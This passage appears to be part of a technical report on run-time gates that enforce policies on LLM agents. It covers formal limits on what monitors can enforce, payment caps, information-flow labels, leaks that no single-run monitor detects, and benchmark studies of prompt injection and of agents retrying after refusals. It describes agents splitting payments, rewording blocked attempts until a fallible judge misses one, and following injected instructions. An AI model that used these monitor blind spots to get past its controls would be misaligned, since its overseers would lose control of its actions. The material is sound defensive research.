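The error can be much larger with more policies. If twenty policies each return 0.05, the formula gives 0.64, but the true probability of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. A company's policies often overlap, like a ban on emailing customer data and a ban on emailing personal data. When they do, the formula tends to overstate the risk, and the gate may block harmless actions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would have caused.

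Independence does not matter for rules that return only 0 or 1, because the formula then correctly gives 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 if it breaks none. Kaptein and colleagues expect most company policies to be rules of this kind.

Another problem with graded policies is that their scores may not be probabilities. One of the paper's examples scores any attempt to send data outside the company by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If that data is at level 3 out of 5, the score is 0.6. This measures how serious a leak could be, not how likely it is. The scores in Kyvvu's product also indicate severity. Calibration would match scores to actual rates of violation, and Kaptein and colleagues call its absence the central open problem in their framework.

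The paper also judges a whole run by the score of its last step, which can overlook a violation earlier in the run. Suppose the assistant reads customer records and emails some of them to Northgate. The email scores 0.6, below the company's blocking threshold of 0.7, so it goes out. The assistant then reports to the clerk. Nothing leaves the company in that last step, so the policy returns 0, and the whole run also scores 0.

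The gate could still have stopped the email, so this flaw affects the company's risk accounting more than how well it enforces its rules. But that accounting is important in the framework because Kaptein and colleagues want a company to set a budget for the expected number of violations across all its agents, and a run that leaked customer data would use none of that budget. Recording the highest score from any step would at least show that something had happened.

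### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a gate that remembers the whole run can't enforce every rule. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Here, a safety property is a rule whose violation always shows within a finite number of steps and can't be undone by anything the program does later.

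One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it next tries to send a message. The company could use a similar rule to stop the assistant from emailing outsiders after it has read customer records. But Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has identified them all.

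In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller may do nothing at all. At every point the seller might still provide it later, so no finite part of the run shows a breach.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a breach shows as soon as the time is up, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit were a number of program steps, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program. Likewise, a gate that can block payments can't ensure that the company pays every invoice within 30 days.

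The company's second rule, that no customer data may leave, is hard to enforce for another reason. Information can leak indirectly, and detecting this may require comparing the run with others that could have happened, which a monitor of one run can't do. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule. One such rule is a ban on all outside email after the assistant has read customer data. It would prevent leaks by email, but also block a harmless message telling Northgate that its money is on the way.

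Schneider's enforcement method works only if the monitor receives every relevant step and the program cannot interfere with the monitor. Reference monitors have the same two requirements.

### A theorem about tool-call gates

Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, but a gate for an agent can refuse one call and let the agent continue. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), Ray proved which rules such a gate can enforce when it can allow, block or replace each action, and the actions it allows are irreversible.

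Ray sets two requirements for effective enforcement. The gate must be sound, meaning the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning it never blocks or changes anything in a run that complies with the rule. The second requirement rules out a gate that blocks every action, which would otherwise qualify as effective.

The theorem covers gates that always make the same decision in the same circumstances, and rules that permit at least one possible run. Such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to determine whether the run so far is acceptable. In Ray's model, that memory is a limited number of stored values and a set of counters, which can include one for each supplier on each day.

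To prove this, first suppose the rule meets both conditions. The gate can then track the run and refuse any action that would make it unacceptable. Now suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule, although at every point it could still have become a compliant run. Because the gate must not interfere with compliant runs, it has to allow every step of this run, and so allows the violation.

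A payment cap meets both conditions. The gate keeps a counter for each supplier and day, and allows a payment only if the counter plus the new amount is within the limit. When the assistant first requests $640 for Northgate, the gate allows it and raises the counter to $640. A second request for $640 would bring the total to $1,280, so the gate blocks it and leaves the counter unchanged. It would still allow a payment of $360. The agent cannot get around the cap by splitting a payment, because the gate adds up the parts. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could choose the date could start a new counter at any time.

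The company's first rule exempts payments that a person has approved, so the gate would also have to store that approval. For the third rule, the gate only needs to record whether the company has withdrawn the assistant's authority.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition. If the assistant has paid Northgate but not confirmed the payment, it may still confirm it, however much time has passed. The gate can't allow the payment and take it back later, because the payment is irreversible. It can't block the payment either, because the assistant might have gone on to confirm it, and the gate would then have interfered with a compliant run. Ray proves that letting the gate substitute other actions does not change which rules it can enforce.

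A different mechanism, called an edit automaton, can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. This works only if the agent can write the confirmation before the payment goes out. If the agent needs the payment system's reference number to write the confirmation, neither will be sent, because the system issues that number only after it receives the payment.

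The company could instead adopt a rule that a gate can enforce, such as blocking each new payment until the assistant has confirmed the previous one. The final payment might still go unconfirmed, but there could never be more than one unconfirmed payment at a time.

The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to any questions the rule depends on. That is reasonable for a payment total, but the second rule requires the gate to recognise customer data in an email, and a judge model (a second AI model that decides whether an action breaks a rule) will sometimes be wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover how well the agent does its job after a refusal.

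*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. A payment cap under Ray's theorem, however, holds for a run of any length. The theorem guarantees only that the agent stays within the cap, so the agent could still pay a forged invoice.

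### Finding rules that never apply

A company with hundreds of policies will want software to check them for mistakes before any agent runs. One basic check is whether a policy can ever apply. In an example from AWS, a policy permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum. No customer can be both, so the policy never permits a refund. Its author meant to write "or" instead of "and". Software can find this kind of mistake because Cedar, the policy language, has no loops or stored state, so the software can turn each policy into a mathematical formula and test whether anything can satisfy it.

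Adding memory to a rule language can make it impossible to check beforehand whether a rule ever applies. Ray considers a language with two counters that can go up and down, and a test for whether each is at zero. This language can imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that applies only if a particular program eventually stops. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no software can determine for every rule in this language whether it ever applies. The gate could still enforce such a rule one step at a time.

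Payment caps avoid this problem if the language is restricted enough. In the language Ray describes, counters only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a day's total is over $1,000, the exact amount no longer matters, so the software has a limited number of cases to consider. It also needs to examine only one supplier, because the rule treats them all alike. The check always finishes, although it may take a long time if the rules are complicated. A cap that subtracted refunds from the day's total would fall outside this language, but that alone would not make it impossible to check.

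A rule can pass all these checks and still not be the one the company wanted. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The software then checks that the policy refers to real tools and does not permit everything or forbid everything. If the translation sets a limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000, the policy is still consistent, and the gate will enforce the wrong limit every time. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Cedar is a different and probably easier language, so translations into it may have a much lower error rate, but a company should still have someone compare the policy with the original rule.

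## Why can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result, and which rules catch it?

Suppose a company limits the total its invoice assistant can pay in a day to $1,000. Northgate Paper sends a $5,000 invoice, and the assistant tries to pay it in five transfers of $1,000 on the same day. A gate that checks each transfer separately allows all five, because none exceeds $1,000. A gate that keeps a running total for the day allows the first transfer and refuses the second, because the second would bring the total to $2,000.

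Other rules concern combinations of different actions. The assistant is allowed to query the customer database and to email suppliers, but an email it writes after a query could contain customer data. Kaptein and colleagues point out that nobody can see this problem by inspecting either step alone. The steps can also belong to different agents. For example, the bank's advisory and trading agents can breach the information barrier between them while each obeys its own rules.

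*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compositional authorisation failures" for cases where every action passes its own check but the actions together break a rule. Computer security research had already shown in the 1980s that a system built from secure parts is not always secure.

### A record that the gate updates

A stateful rule is a policy whose decision depends on what happened earlier in the run. To apply one, the gate keeps a small record of the values that Kaptein and colleagues list. Each update to this record takes the same time, no matter how long the run gets.

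The table shows such a record for a different version of the Northgate run, in which the assistant searches the customer database for an explanation of the $40 charge. The company grades data sensitivity from 0 to 5 and forbids outside email once the assistant has read anything above level 2.

| Step | Most sensitive data read | Approval from a person | Paid to Northgate today |
|---|---|---|---|
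| Start of the run | 0 | No | $0 |
| Read the invoice | 1 | No | $0 |
| Read a customer record | 4 | No | $0 |
| Pay $640 | 4 | No | $640 |
| Try to email Northgate (refused) | 4 | No | $640 |

The gate refuses the email, even if it is harmless, because of the 4 in the second column. It would refuse another $640 payment because of the amount in the last column.

The payment total has to cover every copy of the assistant, so it belongs in the shared record, Σ, not one run's record. Kaptein and colleagues use Σ to store the most sensitive data that each task has read, which sides of an information barrier each agent has seen, and which agents have handed work to others. Once the advisory agent has read deal data, the gate can refuse any action by that agent that involves the trading side.

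A shared total has to stay correct when two agents act at once. If two copies of the assistant each request $640, and the gate reads a total of $0 for both before it records either payment, it will approve both. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this by handling one call at a time. It deducts each call from a quota before the tool runs, and a failed call still counts against the quota because the gate may not know whether the call took effect. For the invoice assistant, this would prevent a second payment after a slow reply, but a payment that actually failed would need new permission.

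Pandey and colleagues tested how much a running total helps. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the user had agreed to only a limited amount overall. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the overall limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs.

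A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any of the three conditions. How often an agent breaks a cumulative rule therefore depends on the model, so the 22 runs don't provide an estimate for agents in general. The comparison between the guards is more informative because it shows that checking individual actions more carefully can do almost nothing to enforce a limit on their total.

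### Rules about order

Some rules require one action to come before another. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which includes a small language for writing such rules. One rule lets a shop's agent look up an order only after it has found the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Without the ownership condition, a customer could identify herself correctly and then have the agent look up someone else's order. Agent-C checks the owner in the shop's records, so the model can't get this wrong.

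When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a record of the run and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether the run could still comply with the rules. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can resume from an earlier point in the text. Commercial models usually don't give outsiders enough access for this, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the start.

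The language can also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. If the agent tries to finish while the file is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error. It can't make the agent close the file, because a monitor that can only stop actions can't force a later one to happen, as Schneider showed.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shop's or airline's policy only in its prompt, it complied in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. With Agent-C, it complied in all of them. It also completed more tasks without breaking the policy, rising from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline. GPT-5 improved by 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points.

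Agent-C was also tested on 17 new retail tasks in which the user wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. The extra checking and generation increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided.

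Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its rules, so perfect compliance is expected. The more useful finding is that the agents finished slightly more of their work under those rules. But the guarantee applies only to the rules as the developers wrote them, and it relies on developer-written functions that look up facts such as who owns an order.

### From a written policy to a gate

Most companies write their policies in ordinary prose, so someone has to translate them into rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the retail policy into Agent-C rules. In this test of a single policy, with a small model as the agent, the generated rules gave the same compliance and task success as the ones the team had written by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong in translation.

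NOMOS is a program that turns a written policy into a gate. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, choosing their conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and the program keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects faulty rules. The gate runs without a model.

The language model proposed 79 rules for an airline policy and 53 for a retail policy, of which 29 (37%) and 7 (13%), respectively, could not work as written. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so the agent could never have started. Software can find this fault without understanding the policy, by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that would satisfy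 it.

Other faults are harder to find because the rule runs but enforces the wrong condition. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying runs recorded before the gate was added. In runs where the agent had succeeded, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

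The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages. If an injected instruction causes the model to output a claim that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores it. A confirmation from the user covers one attempt, so the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS with a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, on the successor to τ-bench. With the gate, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. The 66.3% figure depends partly on a strict reading of the airline rule about user confirmation, and a more lenient reading lowers it to 36.8%. The agent also made far fewer of these calls with the gate, 116 instead of 353, but it completed at least as many tasks.

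Another of their tests, closer to the invoice assistant, used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent reads. The compiled rules allowed payments only to recipients named by the user or found in the account's history. Without the gate, 46.5% of attacks succeeded, and with it none of 288 did. In eight of the 288, however, the agent sent the injected payment to a known recipient, which the policy permits.

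The rule also refused a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. Any new supplier's first invoice would cause the same problem. Overall, the agent's completion rate on harmless banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

NOMOS still needs people to list the conditions for each kind of business and specify which tools can satisfy them. It also checks each rule separately, so two rules that each pass can still block each other's tools.

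### Changing a permission that runs out

Rules with quotas pose a further complication when a company changes them. Developers write the rules for Agenra, the system with the one-call-at-a-time gate, in a special policy language rather than having the system translate them from prose. The part of the gate that applies the rules comes with machine-checked proofs.

Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The gate searches its permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. The agent can delete A and then B.

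Suppose a developer widens the first permission to cover either item. When the agent deletes A, the gate counts this against the first permission, so no permission remains to delete B. But the agent can delete A again under the second permission. Widening the first permission has therefore blocked a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one.

Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old rules will still work under the new ones. On 51 test changes, it approved all 21 that kept the old sequences working and none of the 30 that broke one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these changes themselves and do not present them as typical. Passing the check also does not show that a change is safe. When the researchers raised an agent's limit for sending a report from one to two, every old sequence still worked, but the agent could now send the report twice.

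In trials with attacks, Agenra stopped as many forbidden messages as a simple hand-written guard did. One model, Qwen, sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 attacks without a guard, and in none with either Agenra or the hand-written guard. Agenra's advantage is therefore more in maintaining rules than in blocking attacks. Like the other gates, it relies on developers to describe each tool correctly. In one test, a tool deleted more than its description declared, and the gate allowed it.

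### Labels that follow the data

The record in the Northgate table made the gate block all outside email after the assistant had read one customer record. Information-flow control can be more precise, because it labels each piece of data and combines the labels when data are mixed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually cover integrity (whether the data came from a trusted source) and confidentiality (whether the data are public or secret).

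Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft called FIDES that works this way. A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only people on both lists may read a summary that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. FIDES applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of that action. It may send data only to people allowed to read it.

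Taken literally, the first rule would stop the invoice assistant from doing its job. Invoices come from outside the company, so everything the model does after reading one is untrusted, including the payment. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text under a name, which the main model passes to other tools without seeing the text.

If the main model needs to know something about the text, a second model with no tools can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A hidden instruction in an invoice might make the second model wrongly answer "yes", but a yes or no can't carry new bank details. The company has to decide which actions may depend on such an answer.

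Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on all four of AgentDojo's simulated settings, leaving out the restricted answers. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the label rules in force, none did, whether or not the system hid untrusted text. The rules also prevented a lot of legitimate work, as the task completion rates without attacks show.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label rules | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
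|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the rules restricted few of the necessary tools and the model sometimes mishandled the names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But some of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent.

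Stopping every attack also depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know where attackers will hide their instructions, and a document wrongly labeled "trusted" would get past both rules.

FIDES also misses one kind of leak, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. It tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential note about a cash shortage, then emails Northgate to say its money will arrive on Friday instead of Wednesday. The email contains nothing from the note, but the date may reveal something about it. To prevent such leaks, the company would have to forbid nearly every externally visible action once the assistant has read anything confidential.

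### A violation that no single run shows

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect this kind of leak if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Their example is an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user lets it share when she is free or busy but not why, though it can see the reasons in her calendar.

In this example, a user is free in slots 10 and 11 but busy in another. Her assistant offers her colleagues slot 10 if the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it is a confidential job interview. Either offer would be fine if the assistant made it regardless of why she was busy. But because the offer depends on the hidden reason, colleagues who know the pattern could learn something about her calendar that she did not agree to share.

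A ban on outside email after reading customer data applies to each run individually. Anyone who has the full record of a run can determine whether it complied. The calendar rule is a hyperproperty, which is a rule about a set of runs taken together. Pandey and colleagues write it as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

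Here low is the request and other ordinary input, and hi is the sensitive context, the full calendar. D picks out what the assistant may use from the calendar, namely whether each slot is free. The assistant's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered but not the wording. So if two runs have the same request and free slots, the assistant must offer the same times.

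The proof compares any run with itself. The request, the free slots and the offer are identical, so the condition holds and every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never flags a compliant run must therefore let every run pass, so it detects no violations of this rule. A more sophisticated monitor, or one that records more about the run, has the same limitation.

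This proof depends mostly on its definitions. A company could still prevent the leak by adopting a stricter rule, such as forbidding all offers after the assistant has read the reasons. That rule would also block harmless offers, and under the original rule those blocks count as false alarms. To detect the leak without blocking harmless offers, the company has to compare runs, either while the agent is working or in a later audit.

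Even a comparison may be inconclusive, because a language model's choices are partly random. The assistant might have offered slot 10 once and slot 11 the next time by chance. An auditor would have to run both versions many times and check whether the offers differ more than chance would explain. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can give a certain answer for every possible agent.

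The study then examined the published designs of six systems for controlling agents, including FIDES and CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from the data it reads. It credited each system with the strongest capabilities its design supports, without running the software. The best designs covered seven of the study's eight kinds of failure, but none covered the calendar kind, because none compares one run with another.

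Nine language models also judged the calendar case, in ten variants run three times each. When the judges saw one action at a time, eight of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of the 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the judges saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. All nine always blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider, so the missed leaks were not simply due to leniency.

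The first result is what the theorem predicts, because a judge that sees only one run has no basis for flagging either offer. The second result shows that most of these models can detect the leak when given the right pair of runs. In practice, the company would have to create the second run itself, with the same free slots and a different reason. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the judges flagged harmless pairs, which a company would need to know before relying on them.

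Pandey and colleagues tested whether agents actually leak in this way by auditing Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 scheduling runs in which the free slots stayed the same and only the hidden reason varied. They found no leaks, which ruled out a leak rate above 3.7% at 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the raw output, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that appeared only because the phrasing differed.

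This is good evidence about one model on one task, but the next model might behave differently. The users were safe because this model behaved well, and no monitor that checks one run at a time could have confirmed that it did.

A more dependable remedy is to withhold context that the agent doesn't need. If the scheduling assistant receives only a list of free and busy slots, its offer can't depend on why slots are busy. But the assistant also can't use those reasons helpfully, for instance to suggest moving an unimportant meeting. If another part of the task requires the full calendar, the company can use a separate model call to write the offer from the restricted list.

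The invoice assistant could write to Northgate in the same way, using a separate call that receives only the invoice number, amount and payment date to produce the email. The email's text could not contain customer data, even if the assistant had read some earlier. But the assistant would still decide whether and when to send the email, and those choices could reveal something.

### Facts that are not in the run

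A gate can have a record of every step of a run and still lack the information needed to catch a violation. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a case with no attacker, in which a well-meaning user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is a staffing plan that the personnel department had temporarily stored there, and only personnel staff and managers may read it. Neither its name nor the folder listing shows this.

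Wu and Gong, at the software company Atlassian, built a benchmark of such cases called PhantomPolicy. It has 60 requests that lead to a violation and 60 similar but harmless ones. The simulated company has 30 contacts and 40 documents, and the agent's tools do not show who may read a document or whether a contact is still active. Three of the contacts are named John Chen, and one of them is an outside lawyer who no longer works with the company. Other cases also depend on the agent's earlier steps, as when it reads a document meant for partners, then an internal financial report, and then sends a partner a summary of both.

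Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong checked all 600 runs by hand. The models had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, so a more cautious assistant might do better. The high rates are also weak evidence of poor judgement, because the benchmark hides the facts the models would need to judge well.

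Adding the company's general rules to the prompt, still without the facts about particular people and documents, reduced violations from 286 to 122 out of 300. The effect varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 committing 15 violations in 60 cases and GPT-5.4 nano 51. A model that knows some personnel documents are restricted may hesitate over a "Team Reference Sheet" even if it doesn't know whether that document is restricted. These counts don't show how many harmless requests the models declined.

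Wu and Gong then compared two ways of detecting the violations in the original runs. A filter that searched the visible content for things like salaries and sums of money caught 40% of them. Their own system, Sentinel, caught 88%, with five false alarms. Sentinel has a map of the company's people, documents and permissions. It adds the proposed action to a copy of the map and checks whether the result breaks any of seven rules.

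The comparison shows how much the missing facts matter, but the conditions favoured Sentinel. Its map contained every relevant fact about the simulated company, and the same researchers wrote the cases and the rules. It still missed 37 violations, some because its rules did not cover an unusual case and others because a model did something unexpected. Real company records are less complete. If Northgate's sales contact left last month and nobody updated the supplier record, the gate will let the assistant keep sending him payment details.

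## What does an agent do after it is blocked, and what makes it stop?

When a gate refuses a tool call, the run usually continues. The harness adds the refusal to the prompt, like any tool output, and the model plans its next step. Suppose the invoice assistant has already paid Northgate $640 today and requests the same payment again. The gate refuses because the total would exceed the $1,000 cap. The assistant might tell the clerk and finish. It might request $360 instead, which the cap allows, and leave Northgate with a part-payment that nobody asked for. Or it might email Northgate to promise the rest tomorrow. Each of these steps would be a response to the refusal, so the gate changes the behaviour it is supposed to check.

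How much this matters for safety depends on the gate. A payment cap that the gate can calculate exactly will hold whatever the assistant tries next. A judge model that looks for customer data in emails will miss some of it, and every new attempt is another chance for a miss. Ray gives a formula for the simplest case. If the judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, and the agent attempts H violations, the probability that at least one gets through is

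1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a control misses 5% of the attempts it should block, an agent that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that sends the same email again may get the same verdict, so this estimate is more accurate for agents that reword their attempts than for agents that repeat them.

### Two agents with identical logs

A company can test a gate before installing it by replaying old runs and counting what the gate would have refused. NOMOS found a faulty rule this way, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend a trial period in which the software only records what it would have blocked. But runs recorded without a gate can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because nothing was refused.

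Ray proved in July 2026 that no analysis of such records can make up for this. The proof uses two systems that each take at most two steps. They could be two versions of the invoice assistant, each reading a forged invoice that lists two bank accounts. Without a gate, both pay the first account and finish, so their logs are identical. A judge model is also equally accurate on both. When a gate blocks the payment, one version reports the problem to the clerk and finishes, while the other requests a payment to the second account.

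To prevent every fraudulent payment, the gate has to intervene once with the version that reports the problem and twice with the version that tries again. An estimate based only on the logs and the judge's accuracy has to be the same for both versions, so it is wrong for at least one.

The proof doesn't show that such estimates are usually far off, because it doesn't cover how common persistent agents are. A company that knows how its agent reacts to refusals can rule out one of the two cases. Running the agent in a test environment with the gate switched on would show how it reacts.

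Ray also works out when a gate should block if the agent's reactions are known. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, λ the cost of a violation, and w the cost of blocking a permitted action. Let Γ be how much higher the expected future costs are after a block than after allowing the action. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Suppose p is 0.2, λ is 10 and w is 1, so the left side is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If a block has no effect on what follows, Γ is 0 and the gate should block. If blocks tend to set off further attempts, and some of those get past the gate, Γ might be 2, and the gate should let the suspicious action through. That would be hard to accept if the action were a payment. But the company can also end the run after a block, which prevents further attempts and so changes Γ.

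A gate that keeps a record of its own refusals can do better than one that doesn't. In a small invented model of an agent that retries, Ray compared the gates of each type that had the lowest expected cost while keeping the risk of an unsafe run within 5%. The expected cost was 0.551 for a gate that used the full history of the run, 0.863 for one that used only the judge's current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

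### The same tasks with and without a gate

Ray then ran a small, 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo's tasks with hidden instructions. Each of three conditions had 949 episodes. The conditions were no gate, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge model, and a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 of 949 | none | 25.4% |
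| Gate with the 3B judge | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Gate with the 7B judge | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The 3B judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking more than three-quarters of everything the agent tried. Its blocking was selective, since successful attacks fell by 91% and completed tasks by 29%. Still, few companies would accept an assistant whose calls are mostly refused. The 7B judge interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was so small that it could have been due to chance.

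A separate comparison matched the results of 389 tasks with and without the gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when there was no gate, and five succeeded only when there was one. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. A company that looked only at totals would see seven fewer successful attacks with the 7B judge and miss that the outcome had changed in 51 tasks, 22 of them for the worse.

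Ray takes the 22 attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Blocking almost certainly can do this, but some of the 22 may be due to chance. Agents often act differently on the same task, so two runs without a gate would also have different outcomes on some tasks. Running each task twice without a gate would show how many of the 22 to attribute to chance.

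### Warnings and forced endings

A gate's response after refusing a call can matter as much as the refusal. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on procedures that required them to call tools in a certain order, with certain details, or a certain number of times. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the software did not intervene. In the second, it blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. In the third, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

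The scores below show how fully each model followed the procedures, with 1 meaning that it satisfied every rule.

| Model | No intervention | Warning | Forced ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
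| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. The other two, which had followed the procedures best unaided, did slightly worse. Forced endings produced the highest score for one model and the lowest for three (four according to the paper's text). Models rarely repeated a blocked call, even though doing so would have worked.

An agent can score low under forced endings without doing more forbidden things, because the procedures include required steps that it can't take once its run has ended. The tools were artificial, with names like "tool_a" and simple arithmetic inside, so no one was trying to trick the agents and they had little to gain from persisting. The result is encouraging about honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence about an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

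### Does it help to explain a refusal?

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with and without an explanation. Their gate checks calls against rules written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. In both conditions, the agent learned that its call had not run. The explanation added which rule the call had failed and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Each of five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks under each condition.

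After bare refusals, the agents often tried the same action again. The gate blocked 983 calls for 620 different actions. With explanations, it blocked 719 calls for 526 actions, and the number of actions that the agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48. Those 48 are 9.1% of the actions refused with explanations. The share should not reach 100%, because the policies forbid some actions outright, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

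This seems to conflict with the finding that models rarely insist. The difference may be that Elkoussy and Perez always returned a warning, whereas an agent that receives only a refusal could mistake it for a technical fault. Their smallest model was also about as large as the largest one in the LeanGuard tests.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. The two-point gain from explanations could be chance. The largest model did worse with them, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. But it solved 43 tasks only in the runs with bare refusals, and in 35 of those tasks the matching run with explanations contained no refusal, so the explanations can't have caused the failure. These 35 tasks show how much single runs of the same task can differ.

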